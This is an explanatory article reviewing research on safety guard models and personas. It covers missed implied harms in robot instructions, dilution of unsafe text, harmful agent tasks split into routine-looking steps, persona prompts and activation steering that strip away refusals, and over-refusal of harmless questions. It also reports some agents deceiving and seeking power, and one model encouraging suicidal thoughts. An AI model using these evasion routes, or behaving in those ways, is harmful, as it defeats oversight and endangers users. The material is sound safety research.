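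The annotators saw harm in 82% of the implied instructions, but they also saw it in 10% of the controls, and nobody had asked them to keep false alarms down to 1%. At its loosest threshold, WildGuard flagged a similar share of the controls and let through only 13% of the implied runs, which is about as good as the annotators. Part of the gap between people and guards therefore comes from how readily each flags an instruction. The other guards' results were more mixed, and with so few instructions, WildGuard's match could be luck.

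Few services could run WildGuard at that setting. If a company handled 10,000 robot instructions a day and ten of them had an implied harmful purpose, WildGuard would catch eight or nine of the ten but also stop almost 1,000 harmless ones.

### Why wording matters so much

One likely cause is that guards learn which words tend to accompany harm in their training data. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) found that the safe examples in WildGuard's data tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands. A guard can then classify many training examples correctly from a question mark or an opening word, without identifying what the user wants.

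To find the telling words, they used a statistic called local mutual information. For a word w and a label y (safe or harmful), it is

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) ÷ p(y))

The first factor is the share of examples that contain the word and have the label. The second measures how much more common the label is when the word is present. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, "write" appears in 10% of prompts, and 90% of the prompts containing it are harmful. Using natural logarithms, its score for the harmful label is 0.09 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.053. A word that appears in only one prompt in a thousand scores about 0.0007, even if all the prompts containing it are harmful. The statistic therefore tends to give common words higher scores, and the five words most strongly linked to the safe label were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can".

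Tasawong and colleagues then made nonsense prompts from words drawn at random from the 100 most closely linked to harm. The prompts contained no requests, but WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of them as the number of these words increased. Nonsense prompts made from random vocabulary didn't have this effect.

The researchers also tried to correct for WildGuard's reliance on individual words. Scrambling a prompt destroys most of its meaning but keeps its words, so WildGuard's score for the scrambled version shows how much the words alone affect the verdict. The researchers subtracted some of that effect for words linked to harm. At full strength, the correction raised the share of WildGuard's flags that were right from 69% to 75%, but it lowered the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard caught from 94% to 86%, because the word associations had helped catch real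 harm as well as causing false alarms.

The difference between questions and commands can't explain the robot results, because every version contained the same command. Words for injury also aren't enough to get an instruction flagged. The published examples of direct instructions mention a burn and an illness, yet WildGuard flagged none of the direct instructions. The blunt versions add a statement that the speaker wants the harm to happen, and the guards may be responding mainly to that.

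*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), a companion study of chat requests, supports this reading. It compared indirect, direct and blunt wordings of 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. The flagged share rose from 40% to 99% for Qwen3Guard, from 54% to 99% for WildGuard, and from 59% to 76% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

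To check whether softening the wording also made a request less harmful, Karne sent the requests to a chat model, Gemma 4, and graded its answers against the original request. The model answered 344 requests only when the wording was softer, and for 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer as harmful. This part of the study measured the chat model's behaviour, but it shows that the guards were often missing requests that could still do harm.

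Karne also examined the long lists of numbers that Qwen3Guard, a language model, uses internally to represent text, and calculated how they differ on average between indirect and blunt wordings. Adding that difference while the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma 4 had answered raised the flag rate from 26% to 100%, although the text hadn't changed. Adding the difference between indirect and blunt wordings of harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. So bluntness alone can change this guard's verdict. Karne tried this on only one guard and treats the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

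The guards did much better on indirect chat requests than on robot instructions with an implied purpose, possibly because an indirect chat request still asks for something harmful, so its subject may reveal the harm. An instruction to turn on a stove isn't suspicious by itself, so the guard has to consider it together with the story. Ferrao and colleagues point out that most safety classifiers label a prompt without first working out the user's aim.

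### Signs of harm inside the robot models

Karne and Balaji also tested whether the robot models represent a harmful purpose internally, even though they don't act on it. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. They trained each probe on blunt instructions and controls for some of the tasks, then tested it on a task left out of its training.

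The probes separated harmful instructions from controls almost perfectly in the language and vision-language models that developers build these robots from. Robot training weakened the separation, especially for implied harm. In OpenVLA-OFT, AUROC was 0.27 lower for implied instructions and 0.14 lower for blunt ones than in the vision-language model it came from. In π0.5, AUROC fell by 0.20 and 0.03, respectively. Used as a filter, the π0.5 probe flagged only 12% of implied instructions and 16% of blunt ones, though its threshold was based on few examples.

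The earlier models' nearly perfect scores don't show that they understood the speaker's purpose, because a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.97 on implied instructions. It flagged 57% of them, far more than any guard did at the chat threshold, and none of the controls, though it had the advantage of training on instructions of the same kind. In the published examples, the harmless stories are about preparing for dinner or a book club, while the harmful ones involve a cat, a dog and a teenage son. A classifier could score well by treating any mention of a pet as a warning sign, but it would then flag harmless instructions in homes with pets.

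*The Illusion of Intent* describes the same weakness in probes for malicious intent. When the researchers removed telltale words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, where guessing would score 0.5. Wording is less likely to explain the drop after robot training, because all the models in the kitchen experiment received the same instructions.

### Similar misses in other tests

An error analysis of another guard found both missed harm and false alarms in prompts that used personas. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, trained a small guard on WildGuard's data and examined some of its mistakes by hand. The harmful prompts it missed included indirect requests and requests set inside long stories or given to fictional personas. Its false alarms often came from harmless uses of words such as "punish". It also flagged a harmless request to act as an experienced marketer, which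 began with a phrase common in jailbreaks.

GLiGuard can label a prompt as an attempt to use role-play to get around a model's restrictions. Its default verdict leaves out the jailbreak labels because adding them produced more false alarms on borderline prompts and slightly lowered the average benchmark score. The paper's analysis shows that some misses involved personas but not how many, and the paper describes many of the benchmark labels as debatable.

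Zaratiana and colleagues suspect that long stories dilute the signs of harm. *LongGuard* (2026) tested dilution by hiding unsafe text in growing amounts of harmless text. Across 15 guards, the share of unsafe texts detected fell by more than 50% on average. Repeating the unsafe part as the text grew showed that the proportion of harmful material mattered, rather than the total length. Dilution could therefore make a guard miss one troubling sentence about a character in a long system prompt. It can't explain the kitchen results, because those instructions were only about 40 tokens long.

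Harm can also be spread over several steps. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks for agents that operate computers. Each task has a harmful goal but consists of steps that look like routine work, such as maintaining old code or fixing a bug. The researchers gave four guards the first step alone, then added the later ones.

No guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks when shown only the first step. When shown all the steps joined together, Llama Guard 3 flagged the most, at 27%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%. The Qwen3Guard models had similar rates even though the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest, so Feng and colleagues suspect that the problem is the training data, not model size. The agents often carried out the tasks, and Claude Code running the Qwen3-Coder model did so 74% of the time.

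AgentHazard gives no false-positive rate for the guards, so its 27% isn't directly comparable with the kitchen results. One of its ten strategies pressures the agent to adopt a senior role with the authority to skip normal safeguards, which comes close to a role specification. But AgentHazard doesn't break down the guard results by strategy, so we can't tell whether those tasks were harder for guards to catch. The results do show that a guard can still miss harm when given more of the text.

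### From a backstory to a role

The kitchen experiment covers only one simulated kitchen, five tasks and 51 reasons, all written by one language model. The reasons are backstories about why someone wants a task done. None gives the robot a name, a character or values, so the experiment doesn't measure how often guards flag personas.

Robot instructions are still relevant to role specifications. "Put the cream cheese in the bowl" is harmless in most kitchens, so a filter can notice the harm only by combining the request with a description elsewhere in the text, as with Rex's letter to Mrs Lee.

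The robot instructions are also easier to judge than most role specifications. They are implied requests, so the text contains the act and the likely victim, and most readers can tell what the speaker wants. A disposition such as "always gets paid" doesn't mention an act or a victim. If a guard fails to connect a dog with a bowl of cream cheese, it seems unlikely to predict what Rex would do to someone who has lost her job.

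That is an inference, and it may not hold for some personas. A character sketch full of violent language might set off a guard that reacts to words, even if the author only wanted a villain for a novel. Rex and Victor are harder to catch because their descriptions are mild.

The two cases also differ in how the harm comes about. The robot did the same thing whatever reason the speaker gave, and the danger came from doing an ordinary task in the wrong circumstances. Rex's description is dangerous only if it changes the letter the model writes.

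## Value-based personas on ordinary political topics

A description of someone's values can change what a model writes even when the task is only to comment on the news. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, gave models a political statement and a short persona and asked for a response. In one example, a persona with traditional religious convictions argues against same-sex marriage. Many people hold that view, and it is a normal topic of debate, but a model playing the persona may also demean gay people without being asked to.

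Such a persona is a disposition, like Rex's habit of always getting paid, and the statement it responds to is harmless by itself.

### Topics, personas and scores

The study drew 3,100 of its topics, such as abortion and the death penalty, from online debate portals. Another 8,626 came from news headlines about world events and domestic events in the United States, Germany, France, Russia, China, India, Brazil and Egypt. GPT-4.1 turned each headline into a statement that people could agree or disagree with. For example, one headline became the claim that demolition of the White House's East Wing should stop while the Trump administration reconsiders the building's historic value.

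GPT-4.1 then matched each topic to one of the ten values in the Schwartz Value Survey. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed this list to compare what people in different cultures care about. The values include power (status and control over others), tradition (respect for customs), universalism (tolerance and protection for all people) and stimulation (novelty and excitement). For each topic, GPT-4.1 wrote two personas who would take opposite sides, using items from a Schwartz questionnaire as models. One item describes a man who cares about religious belief and tries hard to do what his religion requires.

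GPT-4o-mini responded to each statement without a persona, with one persona and with the opposing one. The same model also acted as judge and gave each response separate scores:

- Stance runs from −1 (strongly disagrees with the statement) to 1 (strongly agrees).
- Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the response reflects the persona's values.
- Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1. The judge looked for hatred, discrimination and similar faults, and for violations of nine principles based on UNESCO's *Global Citizenship Education* (2015), a guide for teachers.

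With separate scores, the researchers could distinguish a persona that changed the model's opinion from one that made it abusive. They measured how strongly a pair of personas steered the responses by combining stance (s) and faithfulness (f):

relevance = (s₁ − s₂)/2 × (f₁ + f₂)/2

Suppose one persona leads to a stance of 0.8 with a faithfulness of 0.9, and its opposite leads to a stance of −0.6 with a faithfulness of 0.7. The relevance is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. If both personas led to the same stance, the relevance would be zero. Harmfulness isn't in the formula, so two personas who argue politely for opposite sides can score very highly.

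The initial personas were usually too mild to produce harm, so Shen and colleagues ran an automated search that revised topics and personas over several rounds and stored the cases in which a response was harmful. The search found harmful responses for 47% of the debate topics and 55% of the news topics. These percentages measure how often a search for harm succeeded, not how many of an operator's customers' personas would cause trouble.

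The search also changed the kind of persona being tested. The published examples of finished personas include the commander of a paramilitary group and the leader of a defence cartel, both of whom regard disagreement as an attack. They have little in common with the man who tries to do what his religion requires. Shen and colleagues describe the harm as coming from "legitimate persona use", a phrase that fits the values they started with but fits these characters less well.

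### How much the persona changed

The researchers gave the selected pairs to five open models, which anyone can download and retrain. The table shows the average harmfulness score without the persona, with it, and with it after they trained the model on less harmful responses.

| Model | No persona | Persona | Persona, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.369 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.078 | 0.647 | 0.394 |
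| Llama3.1-8B | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.035 | 0.420 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.026 | 0.616 | 0.245 |

These are average scores, so 0.616 doesn't mean that 61.6% of the responses were harmful. The topics were the same in each column, so the persona is the obvious cause of the increase. The personas were tested on GPT-4o-mini during the search, so the increase in all five open models also shows that the harm wasn't limited to one model. Qwen3-8B had the lowest harm score with a persona, which may be partly because it followed the persona least faithfully. Its faithfulness score was 0.639, compared with at least 0.789 for the others.

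GPT-4o-mini judged its own responses during the search, so its scores call for caution. Shen and colleagues had four models from other companies rescore 1,472 of the harmful responses. The share scoring above 0.6 ranged from 70% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Three people also labelled a sample of 60 responses, and on average they agreed with the judge on 93% of those it had rated harmful. They found harm in 24% of the persona responses it had rated safe, which suggests that the judge was, if anything, lenient, though the sample contained only 15 such responses.

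### Training the models to respond differently

As the first step of the remedy, a language model rewrote each harmful response to remove the harm but keep the persona's values, using the judge's explanation and the list of principles. Rewriting lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.662 to 0.299 on the debate topics and from 0.717 to 0.252 on the news topics.

The five open models then learned to imitate the rewritten responses. Harmfulness fell in all five, by 0.152 to 0.371, but stayed far above the level without a persona. Faithfulness usually fell too. In Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.842 to 0.635.

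Shen and colleagues next tried preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Harmfulness and faithfulness both fell a little further in four of the five models, and both rose slightly in the fifth, Gemma3-4B. The training seems to have moved each model along a trade-off between the two without removing the trade-off.

The researchers therefore built the trade-off into the model as a pair of settings, one for safety and one for adherence to the persona, each from 1 to 5. They labelled the training responses with both numbers so that the model would learn what each setting meant. These are the scores that Gemma3-12B achieved, with higher numbers better in both columns:

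| Setting | Safety | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety 5, adherence 1 | 0.989 | 0.183 |
| Safety 3, adherence 3 | 0.778 | 0.654 |
| Safety 1, adherence 5 | 0.377 | 0.946 |
| Safety 5, adherence 5 | 0.792 | 0.747 |

With both settings at maximum, the model still played the persona fairly well and was about twice as safe as at the lowest safety setting. The control worked less well elsewhere. In Llama3.1-8B, increasing the safety setting from 1 to 5 raised the average safety score only from 0.76 to 0.80.

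In one published example, a German naval shipbuilder has begun selling shares to the public, and the model plays the defence cartel's leader, who comes from a military family. With adherence set high and safety set low, the model celebrated national dominance and taunted foreign critics. With adherence low and safety high, it listed considerations on each side and took no view. With both settings in the middle, it supported the sale and spoke with pride of family tradition, but also praised human rights and international cooperation.

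One objection is that users can lower the safety setting. Shen and colleagues reply that the lowest setting only reproduces what the untrained model would write for the same persona, and that whoever runs the model can fix the setting at a safer level. They also trained a version without the unsafe responses. At the lowest safety setting, this raised the safety score from 0.406 to 0.689 but reduced adherence from 0.939 to 0.775.

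All of this changes the model, not the filter, so it would help even where the filter never reads the system prompt. But it requires being able to retrain the model.

### Which values led to harm

The search succeeded more often with some values than with others:

| Value assigned to the topic | Cases | Share with a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 76 | 72.4% |
| Tradition | 695 | 59.7% |
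| Conformity | 151 | 54.3% |
| Security | 617 | 50.1% |
| Benevolence | 61 | 44.3% |
| Hedonism | 33 | 42.4% |
| Achievement | 172 | 41.9% |
| Self-direction | 408 | 40.4% |
| Universalism | 807 | 37.8% |
| Stimulation | 75 | 33.3% |

The cases add up to 3,095, so the table almost certainly covers the debate topics and not the news. Some groups are small, but the difference between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be chance. The plausible range is about 61% to 81% for power and 24% to 45% for stimulation.

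The ranking is harder to interpret. A case counted as harmful if any of its responses was harmful, and each case had two opposed personas. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4.1 produced the second persona by negating the first. Some of the harm listed under universalism may therefore have come from personas that reject universalism. Each case is also listed under the value assigned at the start, before the search revised anything.

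The scoring probably also explains part of the ranking. In Schwartz's scheme, universalism means tolerance and protection for all people, which is very close to what UNESCO's principles recommend. A persona that already agrees with the principles is less likely to violate them. Shen and colleagues similarly observe that dominance and rigid group loyalty conflict with the principles.

An earlier study that measured harm differently found a different pattern. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained 154 versions of Llama 2 on different profiles of Schwartz values, mostly taken from real answers to the European Social Survey. They then sent the models harmful instructions. Models that put more weight on power produced more hate speech and discrimination, but less deception, physical violence and invasion of privacy. Universalism, which is near the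 bottom of the table above, was associated with more deception.

Choi and colleagues tested that last link by telling the universalist models to disregard universalism. The models' average harm score on deceptive requests fell from 3.43 to 2.69 on a five-point scale, while a plain instruction to be safe lowered it only to 2.91. So a filter can't simply treat power as a dangerous value and universalism as a safe one, because the danger depends on what people then ask the model to do.

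The wording of a value probably matters too. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) found that models prompted with Schwartz values can answer questionnaires much as people with those values do, but notes that the prompt's wording may have a substantial effect. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues avoided Schwartz's list because its survey items assume a person with settled preferences and are hard to express in conversation. They instead trained eight models on 15 plainer values, such as empathy and honesty. Training on positive values made the models safer, but every value they tried made them more flattering.

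Values can affect actions as well as opinions. In *Human Values Matter*, model-driven agents formed simulated communities and competed for resources. When the researchers changed certain values, some agents began to deceive and seek power, and some communities collapsed.

### Where a value becomes a harm

Shen and colleagues' results depend on their definition of harm. Under the judge's instructions, a response is more harmful the further it departs from nine global citizenship values and the more it promotes hatred, discrimination, exclusion, dehumanisation or contempt for people's dignity. The values are global awareness, recognition of interdependence, critical thinking, belonging and identity, commitment to human rights, respect for diversity, integrity in action, responsibility for peace and sustainability, and care for the common good.

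This seems a fair minimum, because the principles don't cover whether abortion should be legal or whether a shipbuilder should sell shares, so a persona can take either side without breaking them. In the German example, the model kept its opinion but dropped the taunts. Shen and colleagues accept that critics may find the principles too liberal and too focused on individual rights to be universal. They reply that no other common ground is available, that UNESCO's 194 member states recognise these values, and that anyone who disagrees can run the same procedure with a different list.

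UNESCO's support for the guide is weaker than an endorsement by 194 governments. It presents the material as non-prescriptive suggestions that countries can adapt for teaching pupils aged 5 to 18 and over. The guide notes that people disagree about whether global citizenship complements national citizenship or competes with it. It also includes a notice that the opinions in it are its authors' and do not commit the organisation.

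The nine principles closely match the guide's list of qualities that teachers should develop in their pupils, and such a list is poorly suited to identifying harms. A person who knows little about global issues has a gap in their education but hasn't hurt anyone. Someone who thinks a government should put its own citizens first, or that a religious community should keep its distance from outsiders, may fall short on interdependence or inclusiveness without threatening or insulting anyone. Tradition and conformity rank high in the table, but some of the responses behind those figures may have been conservative rather than harmful.

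Agreement among the judges can't settle this, because the four other models used the same scoring instructions and the human annotators used the same definition. Their agreement shows only that they applied the definition consistently. A better test would score the same responses again for threats, hatred and dehumanisation alone. If tradition stayed near the top, its personas would be producing more abuse. If it dropped to the level of universalism, the original ranking would mostly reflect disagreement with the principles.

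The published examples suggest that much of the harm is real, since they contain menace and contempt as well as strong opinions. But the remedy did more than remove abuse. In the German example, the moderate response gave the cartel's leader a concern for human rights and international cooperation that appears nowhere in his description. A model that adds such beliefs changes the persona's politics as well as its tone. A filter would be much easier to defend if it enforced only a minimum standard, using the part of the definition about hatred and dehumanisation.

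*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things, classifies by topic instead, separating controversial subjects from "non-controversially harmful" ones, such as the exploitation of children. That rule is easier to apply, but it would help little here, because the topics are open to debate and the harm is in what the response says about people.

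### Guard models on persona text

Shen and colleagues did not test a guard model on the personas or the responses, and no other study appears to have measured how often guards flag value-based personas. The harmfulness scores above therefore measure model behaviour, not filter performance.

Several studies on similar subjects measured something else. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers that models gave in character, not the descriptions of the characters. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) used a filter that checks whether a query falls within an agent's assigned job.

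Existing categories give some idea of how a guard would classify such personas. *FlexGuard* (2026) has one category for hate speech, insults and attacks on people's identity, and another for jailbreaks, including role-play that tries to bypass safety rules. A persona who values tradition fits neither, but a response that demeans gay people clearly belongs in the first. This suggests that a filter would work better if it screened the response.

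Even then, guards can perform poorly. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied AI companions, which play friends or partners. GPT-4o wrote characters to suit 1,300 simulated users, and ten models played those characters while another model, acting as the user, pressed for harmful behaviour such as manipulation or control. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one reply to 28.1% with seven. The researchers also trained their own guard to judge the companion's latest reply in context. It scored 68.3 out of 100, while gpt-oss-safeguard, using a matching policy, scored 37.4. Their guard was trained on failures from the same benchmark, which probably raised its score.

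Of the seven-reply conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so at the first reply. A filter that read the character's description only before the conversation began would have had to predict which conversations would become unsafe in later replies.

The closest thing to a filter test on value-laden text comes from Choi and colleagues, who ran Perspective API, a classifier for toxic language, over more than 8,000 arguments they had used to train their models. Only five scored above 50% for toxicity, and none scored above 70%. Yet after the training, the models' rate of toxic output on a standard test was 31%, compared with 17% for the original model. This evidence is indirect, because the texts were training arguments rather than personas, and a toxicity classifier is a simpler tool than a guard model.

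Shen and colleagues are releasing their dataset to approved researchers, who could now run the missing test. The finished personas might make a guard look better than it is, because many guards react to aggressive words and the published examples contain plenty. Testing the guard on the mild personas that the search started from would show whether it also wrongly flags harmless ones, such as a man trying to do what his religion requires.

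## Assigned personalities and refusal

A request filter is rarely the only protection. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so if a filter misses a question about laundering money, the model may still refuse to answer. An assigned personality can weaken this second protection.

The value-based personas responded to ordinary political topics. In most experiments on personality, researchers instead send the model openly harmful requests and check whether it still refuses. A filter that screens the user's message could catch many of these requests without looking at the persona. The personality matters most when the filter misses the request, as guards often did with Karne's indirectly worded requests.

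### Refusing less and doing more harm

In an early study, *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with 90 personas, including dictators, journalists and athletes, assigned through the system prompt. Some personas made its output up to six times as toxic. When asked for toxic remarks, the model complied 13% of the time with no persona and 96% of the time as "a bad person". As "a normal person" it complied 38% of the time, but its remarks were hardly more toxic than those it made without a persona.

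*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that persona text cut GPT-4o-mini's refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the share of answers judged harmful barely changed, from 4.8% to 5.0%. A model can stop refusing without providing useful information, for instance by answering vaguely, so studies that count refusals can reach different conclusions from studies that count unsafe answers.

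Mild personalities change refusals too. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, tested three small open models with five adversarial roles, five benign roles and five ordinary personality traits. Cao sent the models the same requests with and without each one and calculated a flip rate:

flip rate = (request–trait pairs where the trait changed the decision to refuse or answer) ÷ (all request–trait pairs)

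The flip rate was 9% to 18% for harmful requests and 11% to 21% for harmless ones, depending on the model. Benign roles and ordinary traits shifted refusals, as did adversarial roles.

An overall refusal rate can hide these changes. Suppose a model with no assigned trait refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. With a trait, it answers ten of those 80 but refuses ten that it used to answer. Its refusal rate is still 80%, even though 20 of its decisions have changed.

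### Writing a personality or steering towards it

*Persona Non Grata* compared different ways of giving a model the same personality. The researchers built 25 personas from the Big Five, a standard set of psychological traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Ten personas had one trait set high or low, ten combined several traits, four represented dark personality types such as narcissism and psychopathy, and one was neutral.

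The researchers installed the personas in three ways:

- A system prompt described the personality in about 50 words.
- A longer version added five harmless exchanges that showed the character in everyday conversation.
- Activation steering changed the model's internal numbers, known as activations, while it was running.

Steering works much like Karne's experiment on Qwen3Guard. For conscientiousness, the researchers used 200 pairs of sentences, one showing the trait and the other its opposite, and took the average difference in activations as a direction, v. Subtracting v pushes the model away from the trait. For a persona with several traits, they combined the directions:

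new activations = old activations + α × (± v₁ ± v₂ ± …)

Here α sets the strength of the push.

Each version of a model then received about 380 harmful prompts, mostly from public benchmarks. The prompts covered eight domains: medicine, finance and law, cybersecurity, misinformation, violence, privacy, discrimination, and manipulation. Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, so the results measure model behaviour. On a sample of 1,500 answers, its labels agreed with the majority verdict of three automated judges, including itself, 90.5% of the time.

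The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the personas on three of the models.

| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B, steered | Gemma-3-27B, prompted | Gemma-3-27B, steered | Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | Qwen3.5-27B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 2.7 | 72.3 | 7.0 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7 | 81.8 | 12.3 | 11.5 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
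| Conscientious, agreeable and calm | 14.7 | 69.3 | 47.8 | 10.7 | 43.5 | 2.8 |
| Anxious | 31.3 | 8.7 | 23.0 | 11.3 | 33.8 | 4.8 |
| Careless | 41.4 | 29.5 | 42.0 | 9.5 | 47.0 | 4.0 |
| Average of all 24 non-neutral personas | 17.3 | 61.8 | 31.6 | 10.8 | 28.9 | 3.5 |

### The reversal on Llama

When a system prompt gave Llama a conscientious and agreeable persona, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.7% of the prompts. This was among the lowest rates for any persona and close to the neutral persona's 3.3%. When the researchers instead steered Llama towards the same two traits, the rate rose to 81.8%, the highest for any persona. The rate rose in all eight domains, and on violence the steered model gave an unsafe answer to every prompt. The careless persona's rate fell from 41.4% with the system prompt to 29.5% with steering.

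Steering made most personas more dangerous on this model, and a highly open persona scored within a point of the top. The correlation between the prompted and steered rankings across all 24 personas was −0.37, which could be due to chance, and the dark personas did badly under both methods, so the ranking did not fully reverse. The firm result is that a persona can be nearly harmless as text and very dangerous when installed by another method.

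One possible objection is that steering simply produced stronger personalities than the written descriptions did. To check, the researchers had another model rate how strongly three of the personas came across in answers to everyday prompts. The steering strength that best matched the written descriptions was the one they had already used. The match was loosest for the conscientious and agreeable persona, where the ratings differed by about 0.4 points on a scale from −2 to 2, so the check doesn't fully answer the objection.

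A second check is more convincing. The researchers tested five personas at five steering strengths. At the weakest, steering produced fewer unsafe answers overall than prompting did, but the order of the personas was still almost the reverse of their order under prompting. The reversal therefore can't be explained by steering having a stronger effect than prompting.

The way Llama represents these traits may be part of the explanation. Its direction for conscientiousness points slightly away from the direction associated with refusal, so steering towards conscientiousness also steers the model slightly away from refusing. Neuroticism is the only trait that points slightly towards refusal, which fits the low figure for the steered anxious persona. The researchers treat this as a partial explanation that works best for single traits on this one model. Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives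 Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that steering towards a compliant persona can block a refusal late in processing, after the model has computed it.

When asked how to plagiarise without being caught, the prompted persona declined, while the steered one called plagiarism a vital part of academic work and began a numbered list. The steered persona seemed conscientious about the task but no longer considered whether to do it.

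The reversal did not occur on Gemma or on Qwen3.5-27B, where steering had little effect and the personas hardly differed. It recurred on a DeepSeek reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The conscientious and agreeable persona gave unsafe answers 6.3% of the time when set by a prompt and 60% when set by steering. The steering was stronger on that model, but the rate was still 51% in a smaller test at the usual strength.

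### Judging a persona by its virtues

A filter could score personas by how virtuous they sound, and this would work to some extent for personas written in a prompt. The four standard models ranked these personas similarly, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Careless and psychopathic characters were among the more dangerous on all four models, and agreeable characters were among the safer.

But the filter would make serious mistakes even with text. On Gemma, a conscientious, agreeable and calm persona gave unsafe answers 47.8% of the time, more than the careless one, although its description sounds like an ideal colleague. The rate was 12.3% without the calmness and 14.5% for a persona that was only calm, so calmness alone doesn't explain the difference. A competitive achiever, whose profile included low agreeableness, gave unsafe answers 21.7% of the time. A filter that added up virtues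 and vices would probably have rated the achiever as riskier than the calm colleague, which is the wrong order on Gemma and on the other three models.

When prompted with the anxious persona, Llama gave unsafe answers almost ten times as often as with the neutral persona, even though worrying isn't a vice and one might expect an anxious character to be cautious.

Steering leaves no text for the filter to screen. It requires access to the model's activations, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have, but anyone with suitable hardware can steer an open model. A company that wanted a more diligent and considerate assistant could steer Llama towards those traits and unintentionally remove much of its tendency to refuse, without changing the system prompt. Training can also change a model's persona without changing the prompt. In both cases a filter can still check the answers, which is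 how *Persona Non Grata* detected the problem.

Even when everything is in writing, the description is only part of what matters. Adding the five everyday exchanges cut Gemma's average from 31.6% to 2.8% and the calm persona's figure from 47.8% to 6.8%, but it lowered Qwen3.5-27B's average only from 28.9% to 23.0%. Some of the improvement may come from the exchanges themselves, since neutral exchanges with no persona also made Llama slightly safer. A filter that scored only the 50-word description would have given it the same score with or without the exchanges.

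These tests used open models and extreme versions of each trait, and each prompt was a single question with no prior conversation. Milder personalities might have smaller effects.

### How the effect changes during a conversation

A role specification stays in place as a conversation gets longer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured what happens over long conversations by testing seven models with eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that turns on its crew, and Michael Scott, the manager in the American version of *The Office*.

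The researchers first recorded conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers then chose ten points, from an empty conversation to the complete one, and asked each model a set of test questions at every point. This let them measure the effect of conversation length without holding a new conversation for each question.

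The questions came from XSTest, a set of 450 that includes harmful questions and harmless ones with similar wording, such as how to kill a neighbour and how to kill a Python script (stop a computer program). Another model labelled whether each response contained an explicit refusal, and a human checker agreed with 98% of the labels in a sample of 50.

At the start, models with a persona did worse on both kinds of question. They answered more of the harmful ones than the same models without a persona, and they also refused more of the harmless ones. The persona had therefore not just made them more permissive. In one case a model playing Juno MacGuff, a sarcastic teenager from a film, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address, while the same model without a persona explained that she lives in Disney's fictional world. (That exchange came at the end of an interview.)

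As the conversations continued, the models refused more of the harmful questions and behaved more as they did without a persona. The increase in refusals was already clear at the first checkpoint, about 11 rounds in. Refusals of harmless questions rose in the interviews and fell in the conversations about tasks. After a long interview, for example, a model playing a witch refused to help stage a massacre for a television show, although it had readily given advice at the start.

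The figures for harmful questions probably overstate the danger, because any response without an explicit refusal counted as an answer. When asked how to snipe a politician, a model playing Michael Scott talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the public. That response would count as an answer under the judge's instructions, but it would not help anyone shoot a politician.

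Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona description, so the model returns to its default behaviour. Their other measurements support this. Over time, the models used words typical of their characters less often and words typical of the default assistant more often, and their personality scores moved towards those they had without a persona. Larger models kept to their characters better but still drifted. The drift can start early. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research that found significant departures from instructions within eight rounds.

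Liao and colleagues' AI companions became less safe as simulated users kept pressing them, so long conversations are not necessarily safe. The subject of a conversation matters as well as its length, because it can draw a model away from its default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tracked this movement in the activations of three open models. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models close to their usual character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

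The experiment with fictional characters also has limits. Its conversations were artificial, and the longest were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat. The characters were famous, so the models' training data probably included text about them. A character invented by an operator, such as Rex, might fade at a different rate.

### One text with several levels of risk

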